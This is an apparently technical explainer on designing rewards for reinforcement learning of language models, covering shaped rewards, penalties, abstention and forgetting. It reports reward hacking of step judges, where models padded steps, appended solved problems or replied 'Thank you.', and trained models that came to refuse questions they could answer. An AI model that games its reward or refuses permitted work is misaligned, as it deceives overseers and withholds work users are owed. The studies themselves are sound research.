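Hu and colleagues deliberately do not set the final potential to 0. All eight attempts in one group failed. Two agents submitted incomplete work, five ran out of space for text, and one completed the database but never submitted it. With a final reward alone, or with the final potential at 0, all eight would have had the same total reward, and the model would have learned nothing from them under GRPO. With the progress term, the update favours the attempts that got furthest.

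Adding intermediate rewards may change which policy is best. A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so no single failure outscores a success, but a policy that always fails can still have a higher average reward than one that sometimes passes. A policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.125, while one that never passes but always gets 80% of the way averages 0.20, so training would push the agent toward the second policy.

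To isolate the effect of the reward, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks in several ways and tested it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam:

| Reward during training | Mean score, one attempt | Mean score, best of five | Tasks fully solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Final result only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 |
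| Final result and change in progress | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Final result and level of progress, every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 |

Training on the final result alone achieved nothing here and used almost twice as much computing time per step. Rewarding changes in progress raised the partial scores, but the agent fully solved only one more task. This is weak evidence that such rewards help an agent complete tasks, because the partial scores measure nearly the same thing that training rewarded.

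The last row of the table shows a problem similar to the circling bicycle. The agent was rewarded again on every turn for its current level of progress, like a cyclist rewarded for being near the goal, and more of its attempts ran out of space before it submitted anything.

The score also depended on how the algorithm compared turns. An agent that has done most of the work can make little further progress, so its late turns look poor compared with the average over whole attempts. Hu and colleagues compare each turn with the same turn in the other attempts. When they used one average for all turns, the best-of-five score was 0.35 instead of 0.40.

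Training with progress rewards also raised a 27-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 4% to 10% on tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Some of that gain may come from the new training tasks rather than the progress rewards. A much larger model's pass@1 on the same tasks rose from 29% to 37%, but its pass@5 stayed at 56%, so training mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

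### A model that planned and never solved

A learned judge is easier to exploit than a comparison with known results. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on human ratings of single steps in mathematical solutions and used its scores as rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they summed the scores in the usual way, training collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

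One of their examples makes the cause visible. A wrong solution had nine steps, which the judge scored as follows:

| Steps | Content | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Thinking about the problem | 0.97, 0.75, 0.99 | 2.71 |
| 4–9 | Trying to solve it | 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32 | −0.17 |

The judge correctly marked down the errors, but the whole attempt still earned 2.54. It would have earned 2.71 if the model had stopped after the third step. Training therefore made the thinking steps more likely and the solving steps less likely, until the model discussed problems without solving them.

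Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. Each step's return is the lowest score from that step onwards, and steps after the worst one get 0. In the example, the first seven steps get −0.70 and the last two get 0, so a model can't make up for an error by adding steps that the judge scores highly. In practice they used a slightly smoothed version. A model trained this way on the judge's scores alone averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for one trained with rewards based on the final answer, and it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps.

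Using the minimum step score only delayed the exploitation. A very short answer contains no bad step, so it scores well under this rule too. Around step 270, the judge's rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The judge scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't depend on whether a solution follows.

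Adding a reward for the correct final answer on a tenth of the roughly 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3%. Most of the five-point lead over final-answer rewards alone came from one competition set, on which the model solved nine more of 40 problems. The average lead on the other four benchmarks was about 0.6 points. The evidence that a few final-answer rewards kept the judge's rewards usable is therefore stronger than the evidence that combining the two works better than final-answer rewards alone.

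Averaging the scores creates a different loophole. If one of four steps is wrong, the average is 0.75, but adding six trivial correct steps raises it to 0.9. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a model that padded its solutions this way when the average step score made up 40% of its reward, and the number of steps kept rising along with the reward. In another run, the model failed the problem it was given, then appended a different, already solved problem, and the judge gave it full marks for that one.

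### Deciding whether to shape

If the agent already succeeds in some attempts at most tasks, the final reward gives it something to learn from, and the designer can leave it alone. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that every added reward is one more thing for the policy to exploit. When almost all groups fail, adding easier tasks is usually the safer first step. If there are none, this is a reasonable order of work:

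1. **Choose what to measure.** A result that a program can check, such as the contents of a file, is harder to fake than a judge's opinion. Avoid paying for habits such as making many searches. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that rewards for patterns of action can change which policy is best.
2. **Reward changes, including losses.** A bonus on every step favours long attempts. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that even a one-time bonus for a milestone, which can't pile up, may change which attempts the agent prefers.
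3. **Decide what happens at the end.** Setting the final potential to 0 protects the best policy, but leaves GRPO with no contrast between total failures. Keeping it gives contrast, and then its weight should be small compared with the reward for success.
4. **Score some invented attempts before training.** Include a direct success, a near miss, doing nothing, undoing and redoing the same work, padding, and stopping early. Success should score highest, and none of the tricks should earn more than doing nothing. Hu and colleagues ran 14 such tricks against every task and rejected the task unless all of them scored 0. They also kept the code of the progress scorer separate from that of the final checker, so that a bug in one would not carry over to the other.
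5. **Train a second agent on the final reward alone.** Give it the same starting model, tasks and computing budget, and compare the two on new tasks by the final check. The shaped reward is no use for this comparison, because only one of the agents has learned to collect it.
6. **Plot the intermediate reward and the success rate separately.** If the first rises while the second falls, as in the run with the "Thank you" answers, stop and read some attempts. Changes in the number of steps or in the share of unsubmitted work can give an earlier warning.
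7. **Remove the intermediate reward before the end of training.** Reduce its weight to 0 and continue with the final reward alone. If the success rate then climbs, the shaping had been pulling the agent away from the real task.

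## Setting the penalty for a wrong answer or an unwanted act

The size of a penalty makes no difference to GRPO when an attempt can only succeed or fail. It matters when the agent has a third option, such as saying "I don't know" or working more slowly and safely, because the rewards then have to reflect how much worse one outcome is than another.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A model that is right with probability p averages p − (1 − p)c when it answers. This is more than 0 if

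p > c/(1 + c)

| Penalty c | Answering pays above a confidence of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should abstain. Without a penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess can increase an agent's reward and can't reduce it.

For any three scores, the threshold is

(score for "I don't know" − score for wrong) / (score for correct − score for wrong)

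The minimum confidence at which a model should answer depends only on the gaps between the scores for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a threshold of (1 − 0)/(2 − 0), or 50%, the same as scores of 1, 0 and −1. Scores of 4, 3 and 0 give a threshold of 75%, although none of them is negative.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring encourages confident errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who guesses when unsure scores higher than one who leaves blanks, and a model that never expresses uncertainty likewise scores higher than an otherwise identical model that does. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models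 to such benchmarks therefore encourage confident guessing.

In their explanation, a model already makes errors after pre-training, especially about facts that occur once in its training text, such as an obscure person's birthday. Right-or-wrong scoring then keeps later training from removing these errors.

The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. (For t = 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) The argument also appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

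The argument proves which strategy scores best, but a trained model may not learn it. In the experiments below, right-or-wrong rewards removed "I don't know" almost completely, as predicted. The effects of three-level rewards are less predictable.

### Experiments with three-level rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with GRPO on factual questions, using two reward schemes. The first gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The second was the same except that it gave 0 for "I don't know". When a group of sampled responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the first scheme gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing from the group, while the second makes abstaining more likely.

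These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four sets of questions, in percent:

| Setting and training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With search results: untrained | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| With search results: right-or-wrong | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| With search results: three-level | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| From memory: untrained | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| From memory: right-or-wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
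| From memory: three-level | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

With search results, the third level lowered the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points and the share of correct answers by 7.8 points. If the model withheld those answers, only about 21% of them would have been right. That is far below the 50% threshold, so most of the abstentions were justified.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for "I don't know". On their main test, CRAG, with search results, this had the effect that the formula predicts:

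| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that 0 works best, but they rank the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same scale as the middle reward. If a wrong answer counted three times as much as a correct one, the model in the last row would rank first. The designer has to decide how bad a mistake is before comparing the models.

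Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same two base models as Wei and colleagues on another set of questions and found a much larger drop in correct answers. With Llama, three-level rewards cut wrong answers to 11.5%, but correct answers fell to 34.9%, compared with 56.3% under right-or-wrong rewards. With Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers fell from 37.0% to 11.9%, and the model declined to answer 83% of the questions. The training data and settings differed, so the two studies don't measure the same trade-off.

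Gao and colleagues trace the loss to an "abstention trap". Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer. If seven of eight attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65. With small batches, the model soon abstained on every question. All attempts in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

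Their remedy bases the reward for abstaining on the whole group of attempts. Abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any attempt in the group is correct, and +1 if none is. In a first stage, half of the questions use ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to decline. Llama then answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly. Using right-or-wrong rewards for all the first-stage questions failed, because the model stopped saying "I don't know" and the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

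Part of this gain comes from a lower threshold for answering. With eight attempts, if the other seven all give answers, the group rule makes answering worthwhile from a solve rate of about 20%. The rule is therefore unsuitable for a designer who wants the agent to answer only when its solve rate is above 50%.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the threshold at 50% but strengthens the signal. If a share s of the answers in a group is correct, it adds 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention. This beat plain three-level rewards on 17 of 31 datasets, hardly better than chance, with one training run per method. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses separate reward scales for answerable and unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, "I don't know" earns −1 and a mistake earns 0. On unanswerable ones, abstaining earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing. This discourages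 needless refusals, but it also encourages guessing on answerable questions.

### When a model stops answering altogether

Chow's rule treats every question separately, but a model uses the same parameters to answer all of them. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is c = 3, and a model is right 95% of the time on half of its questions and 25% on the rest. Answering earns 0.8 on average on an easy question and −2 on a hard one. The best policy answers only the easy half and averages 0.4. Answering everything averages −0.6, and declining everything averages 0. Training on the hard questions pushes the model towards "I don't know" more strongly than training on the easy ones pushes it towards answering. If the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart, it learns to decline the easy questions too.

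Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the size of the penalty on grade-school mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was right in 70% of its answers before training. For that accuracy, the break-even penalty is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3:

| Penalty c | Threshold | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | Declined 1% and 3% of problems in two runs |
| 1.9 | 65% | Declined 3% |
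| 2.9 | 75% | Answered 94% |
| 9.4 | 90% | Declined at least 99% in both runs |

With a penalty of 2.9, answering at first earned less reward on average than declining, but the model's accuracy passed 75% within 40 updates, before it had stopped answering. With a penalty of 9.4, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It had learned to decline regardless of its chance of solving each problem.

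Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, found the same collapse on factual questions. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering questions the model knew fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they switched off the rewards only on hard questions in a control run, the model kept answering the easy ones.

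The average reward rises during such a collapse, from −0.6 to 0 in the example above, so the reward curve looks like progress. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent the collapse. The gradients of the reward and the KL penalty both contain the factor π(1 − π), where π is the probability of answering, which shrinks as π approaches 0. If the original model answered 90% of the time, the KL penalty's gradient is about sixty times smaller at π = 0.1% than at π = 50%.

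Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the designer's choice of penalty. If one of eight attempts gives a wrong answer and seven abstain, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty c is 1 or 9. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. A model that rarely answers therefore learns as if c were 1, which sets its threshold for answering at 50%. Subtracting only the mean keeps the penalty at its intended size.

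Che and colleagues propose taking "I don't know" out of training. The model always answers and reports a confidence q, and it earns

2 × Y + 1 − (Y − q)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards honest reports. A model that is right 80% of the time averages 0.84 on the last two terms if it reports 0.8, and 0.80 if it reports 1. The first term keeps accuracy worthwhile. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time would average 0.79 for an honest report, but could earn 1 by always being wrong and reporting 0.

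After training, the designer withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold, and can change the threshold without retraining. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a small added readout of the model's internal state, so these results don't establish that confidence stated in words would work as well.

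### Penalties for side effects, cost and length

Penalties for unwanted acts involve the same kind of comparison. Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver a parcel by a fast route, which earns 10 and knocks over four boxes, or by a careful route, which earns 8 and knocks over one. It can also stand still and earn 0:

| Penalty per box | Fast route | Careful route | Stand still | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
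| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 0 | Fast route |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | Careful route |
| 10 | −30 | −2 | 0 | Stand still |

Any penalty between about 0.67 and 8 makes the careful route best. With a smaller penalty the robot ignores the boxes, and with a larger one it does nothing. If the robot could end the attempt early, that would also avoid later penalties, as jumping into the pit did in the grid game.

The right penalty for a skilled robot can be too high for one that is still learning. Suppose the learning robot completes either route only one time in five but knocks over the same number of boxes on each attempt. At a penalty of 2, the careful route averages 0.2 × 8 − 2 = −0.4, so standing still is best and the robot may never learn to deliver.

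A penalty on length tends to discourage work on hard problems first. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and each 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.1. Reasoning still earns more than guessing on an easy problem, where 2,000 tokens of reasoning succeed 80% of the time and average 0.6, while a 100-token guess succeeds 20% of the time and averages 0.19. But guessing earns more on a hard problem, where 10,000 tokens of reasoning succeed half the time and average −0.5, while a 100-token guess succeeds 5% of the time and averages 0.04.

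Bottman and Oblomkov measured both kinds of mistake in a 3-billion-parameter model that judged short programs. Calling any program correct earned 0.3, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. Reporting a bug earned a larger amount, but only with an input that exposed it. These are the shares of programs judged correctly, in percent, with one run per setting:

| Reward for a proven bug | Faulty programs | Correct programs |
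|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 |
| 0.39 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.82 | 74 | 79 |
| 1.23 | 93 | 45 |

The model approved every program at the lowest reward, but at the highest it called more than half of the correct programs faulty, even though it received no reward for doing so. The model uses the same verdict words for both kinds of program, so strongly rewarding "buggy" on faulty programs also made it say "buggy" more often about correct ones.

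### A fixed limit with an adjustable penalty

It is often easier to say how much harm is acceptable than what each unit of harm should cost. **Constrained reinforcement learning** lets the designer set a limit d on the average cost, and an algorithm finds the penalty. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) gives the usual form. The policy maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

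while a slower rule adjusts the penalty λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

Here η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is one knocked-over box per delivery, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The robot takes the fast route and knocks over four boxes, three too many, so λ rises by 0.3. After three such updates, λ is 0.9. The fast route is now worth 6.4 and the careful one 7.1, so the robot switches to the careful route. It then knocks over one box per delivery, which is the limit, so λ stays at 0.9.

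*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) compared an early method of this kind with fixed penalties. A simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a circle but had to stay within a safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, it collected rewards but broke the safety limit by a wide margin. With a penalty of 5, it stayed within the limit but never learned to earn rewards. The constrained method found a workable balance by itself. A fixed penalty between 1 and 5 might also have worked, but the researchers tried only 1, 5 and 50, and the designer would have had to find the right value by trial and error. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reported fewer and smaller violations with learned penalties than with fixed ones.

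*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) warns that the agent can break the limit during training because the adjustment takes time. The penalty can also overshoot or swing back and forth. If the limit in the example were two boxes, the careful route would stay below it, λ would fall until the fast route scored better, and the cycle would start again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adjusts λ much as a thermostat adjusts heating, based on the current excess, the excess accumulated so far and the speed of change.

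A robot can stay within a limit on penalties by standing still, so the limit alone doesn't prevent passivity. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) instead sets a minimum level of success and minimises the penalty while meeting it. This suits tasks where doing nothing is the more likely failure.

### Recognising and correcting a badly set penalty

The designer should first calculate what an agent would earn by always declining or doing nothing. If the reward rises to exactly this value and stays there, that suggests the agent has become passive. Plotting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, or successes and penalties, reveals this much earlier.

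If a model is forced to answer a sample of the questions it declined and its accuracy is above the threshold, the model is too cautious. If it keeps answering questions on which its solve rate is well below the threshold, the penalty is too small or the normalisation has weakened it. The same is true if an agent's measured side effects are no lower than in a run without a penalty.

A model that has stopped answering may not start again when the penalty is lowered, because it produces no answers to reward. One 7-billion-parameter model in the experiments by Che and colleagues did recover, but only after about 6,000 updates. Returning to a checkpoint where the model still answered is usually quicker. The designer can then lower the penalty c until c/(1 + c) is below the model's average accuracy, or add easier questions, and raise c again in steps as accuracy improves.

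Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments support this order. In a logic task, a model could get a guaranteed 0.6 points by claiming without proof that a statement followed from given rules, or 0.83 points by showing that it didn't follow. When the model trained with these rewards from the start, its share of honest verdicts on statements that didn't follow dropped to 4–15% in three runs. When a copy trained first with points only for proven verdicts and then with these rewards, its share stayed at 67% or higher in all three. These results don't establish whether such a habit survives later training on other tasks.

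If an automatic penalty swings widely, a smaller step size η or a cap on λ usually reduces the swings. If the penalty keeps rising while the cost stays above its limit, the agent may be unable to meet that limit, in which case the designer has to relax the limit or give the agent a safer way to do the task.

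## Checking what the agent retains and how it generalises

An agent can score well on the tasks it trained on and still have become worse overall. A language model trained on competition mathematics may follow instructions less reliably, fail on next year's problems, or respond badly to unusual prompts. These faults need separate tests for old skills, new problems of the same kind, and behaviour in new situations.

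### Whether learning from failures protects old skills

**Catastrophic forgetting** is a drastic loss of earlier skills during new training. Reinforcement learning usually causes less of it than training an agent to imitate answers from a person or another model. This may be because reinforcement learning also uses failures, while imitation uses only good answers.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on seven sets of questions, one after another. The model's final scores were on average 10.4 points below its best score on each set with imitation, and 2.3 points below with GRPO. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with imitation and rose to 48.3% with GRPO.

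Other researchers cite Lai and colleagues' paper for the view that failures explain the difference in forgetting between GRPO and imitation, but its June 2026 version gives another explanation. GRPO makes no update when all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, while imitation always pushes the model towards the given answer, even if the problem is far too hard for it. The paper's own results fit this explanation poorly. When Lai and colleagues removed the problems that the model couldn't solve before training, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. It shouldn't have risen if those problems contributed only noise.

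The comparison with imitation was also uneven. Imitation used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, and the model learned much less with GRPO on some datasets. On questions about medical images, it finished at 41.3% with GRPO and 62.2% with imitation. Learning less may itself have reduced how much the model forgot.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested the role of failures directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on chemistry questions with four methods:

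| Source of the answers | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own fresh attempts | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | Imitation | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much of its old skills a model kept when different training methods reached the same accuracy in chemistry. REINFORCE trained only on successes kept about as much as GRPO, which also learns from failures. SimPO, which learns from failures but uses off-policy data, forgot about as much as imitation. They therefore attribute the better retention to on-policy data, and their results contradict the idea that training on failures protects old skills.

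This comparison covers one small model and one task. SimPO also uses a different formula from GRPO, and its wrong answers came from another model, so the trained model may not have made the same mistakes. The result for on-policy training is better supported, because a second group found much the same on more tasks.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation, GRPO and the same successes-only version of REINFORCE. The table gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

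| Model and new task | Imitation | Successes only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
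| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Training on successes alone caused almost no forgetting in four of the six cases. On instruction following, it made both models forget more and improve less than with GRPO, so training on failures too may help somewhat there. In most of the other cases, including failures mainly helped the model learn the new task.

The attempts have to be fairly recent. When Chen and colleagues trained models on successes from a single round of sampling at the start, the models forgot a lot. Sampling again before each pass through the data reduced the forgetting to little or none.

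### Why fresh attempts might help

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy data by how far the policy has to move. In the earlier example of a model that solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10%, the closest policy that is always right uses algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25%. Its KL divergence from the original is log₂(1/0.4), or 1.3 bits. A model that imitates a teacher who always uses geometry is also always right, but it ends up log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 finds the closest policy that is always right.

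One experiment tested whether distance predicts forgetting. A small network learned to recognise digits and items of clothing, then trained further only on telling even digits from odd ones. When shown an even digit, it could give any even digit as a correct answer, so many different policies were equally accurate. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while changes in its parameters explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

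A model trained by imitation forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the digit labels that required the smallest change. So imitation doesn't have to cause forgetting. The forgetting comes from copying answers unlike the model's own. In a similar example from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model that imitated a Qwen model forgot more broadly than another Qwen model that imitated the same teacher. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified model that imitating even correct answers can cause forgetting, because the learner also copies their style.

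KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably outside these experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. In one of their comparisons, a small Llama model lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39 and 28.9 points at a divergence of 48. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a model that kept more of its old skills after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even though reinforcement learning produced the larger KL divergence.

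### When the learning rate matters more

Later work suggests that many comparisons exaggerated how much imitation makes a model forget. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran the case in the table where the Llama model lost 38.5 points after imitation. With a lower learning rate and a different batch size, imitation matched GRPO's gain in general knowledge with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, in a different case, but the model then learned too little.

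Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the data's source more cleanly. A small model learned to match a larger one's token probabilities, either on its own attempts or on the larger model's answers, with everything else held fixed. The source made much less difference to performance on other tasks than the learning rate did. Average scores on those tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times as high.

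On-policy data can still reduce forgetting. In Joshi and colleagues' best imitation run, the model gained 23.3 points on bar exam questions and lost 9.9 elsewhere. An on-policy method that learned from the same example answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that a model forgot less when it learned on its own attempts than when it imitated the same teacher's answers.

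Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget badly. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five recent sets of image-reasoning problems, one after another. They argue that earlier studies used old datasets, which models might already have seen in pre-training and would therefore forget less easily. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO, the model's average score across the five sets fell from 70.1%, measured on each set just after training on it, to 55.9% at the end. With imitation, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%.

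A KL penalty didn't reliably prevent this. The usual penalty compares the two policies on the new task, so, as Luo and colleagues point out, a model can stay close to its old behaviour on that task while changing elsewhere. They instead penalised changes to the parameters that had moved most on earlier sets, which raised the final average to 67.3%.

Retention is therefore a weak basis for choosing between training on successes alone and training on failures too. There is more evidence that training on fresh attempts and using a moderate learning rate help protect old skills.

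### New problems of the same kind

The choice between training on successes and training on failures matters more for new problems. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They calculated GRPO's advantages from all the attempts, then removed either the successes or the failures before the update, so the remaining attempts kept the same advantages as in ordinary training.

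These are the scores in percent. The science column averages two tests in subjects outside the training set, and the last column averages four mathematics tests with distracting examples in the prompt:

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Science | Distracting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 28.8 | 23.6 | 29.9 | 38.5 |
| 1.5B, both | 36.4 | 26.9 | 33.9 | 42.4 |
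| 1.5B, failures only | 35.0 | 26.3 | 37.0 | 45.4 |
| 1.5B, successes only | 34.0 | 23.8 | 34.1 | 39.7 |
| 7B, before training | 55.3 | 38.9 | 54.9 | 42.6 |
| 7B, both | 54.4 | 39.7 | 63.9 | 44.4 |
| 7B, failures only | 54.9 | 39.9 | 63.8 | 45.6 |
| 7B, successes only | 49.2 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 42.7 |

(For the 7B model with distracting prompts, the paper prints averages over only two of the four tests.)

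On the 2025 AIME, training on failures alone did about as well as training on both failures and successes. Training on successes alone did worse, by about 2.5 points for the 1.5B model and 7 points for the 7B model. The 2.5-point gap is worth less than one of the test's 30 problems. Failures-only training also had a small lead with distracting prompts at both model sizes.

Mu and colleagues conclude that successes help a model fit its training data and that failures help it generalise. The 7B results support only the claim about failures. On a sample of the training problems, the successes-only model scored 68.8%, below both the failures-only model (71.1%) and the model before training (70.4%). Successes-only training thus seems to have damaged this model rather than overfitted it to the training problems. Tang and colleagues' validation results for the same 7B model also suggest this.

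Some of the small model's gain on the science tests may only reflect better answer formatting. Before training, it scored 15.7% on one of the two tests, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options, probably because it often failed to give an answer in a form the checker could read.

In a longer experiment, Mu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model in three stages, raising the limit on answer length at each stage. Training only on failures throughout gave an average of 49.0% on ten tests, compared with 47.5% for training on both successes and failures. Almost all of this lead came from the tests with distracting prompts. Training on failures alone for two stages and then on both gave the highest average, 49.6%.

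These results suggest that a model trained only on its successes generalises somewhat less well. A likely reason is that it loses entropy faster, as also happened with RAFT, and so has fewer approaches to fall back on when its usual one fails. But more weight on failures isn't always better. When Decugis and colleagues doubled the weight on failures, pass@1 on the AIME rose but pass@100 fell.

An advantage on new problems can also disappear with further training. In experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, on-policy data helped models solve harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but the advantage didn't reliably last through a later stage of reinforcement learning. The designer should therefore test the final model as well as the intermediate ones.

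### Aims and prohibitions in new situations

An agent that learned to pursue something may behave differently in new situations from one that learned to avoid something. According to an argument from shard theory, an informal account of how rewards build up an agent's tendencies, learned aims extend to new situations on their own, but learned prohibitions don't.

Suppose training rewards an agent for drinking juice. Its tendency to approach juice leads it to more juice and more reward, which strengthens the tendency and links it to more situations. The agent may eventually learn to plan ahead for juice. A learned rule against killing people doesn't reinforce itself this way, because it takes effect when the agent is about to kill someone, and obeying it doesn't lead to more occasions for obeying it.

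The rule against killing may therefore stay crude while the agent's other aims become more sophisticated. An agent with another strong aim might then find plans that kill people too indirectly to trigger the rule. If this is right, training an agent to protect people is better than training it not to kill them.

One objection is that only differences in reward matter. Rewards of 1 for a safe outcome and 0 for a harmful one have the same gap as rewards of 0 and −1, and GRPO turns both into exactly the same updates. Defenders reply that both schemes have the same best policy, but a real agent's behaviour also depends on which tendencies training strengthened along the way. That reply is somewhat convincing for learners without a baseline, such as the bandit agents that settled on whatever they had tried first, but not for GRPO with a single reward per attempt.

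The sign of the rewards can also matter when an agent can avoid a decision altogether, as in the game with the pit. If a robot earns 0 for staying out of a room, it will enter to choose between tasks worth 2 and 1, but not to choose between tasks worth −1 and −2.

Another reply is that what the agent learns depends on how much its choices change the reward, rather than on whether the reward is positive or negative. If an agent already avoids a harm in 999 of 1,000 attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain any difference in reward, so further training with GRPO changes its behaviour little. A goal also produces no difference in reward if the agent always achieves it, or if it never does, as with finding juice in a desert. On this account, the agent learns only a crude form of a prohibition that is easy to obey. Where accidents are likely, avoiding harm may take as much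 planning as reaching a goal. Even avoiding mouldy food can mean throwing out old food and shopping for fresh ingredients.

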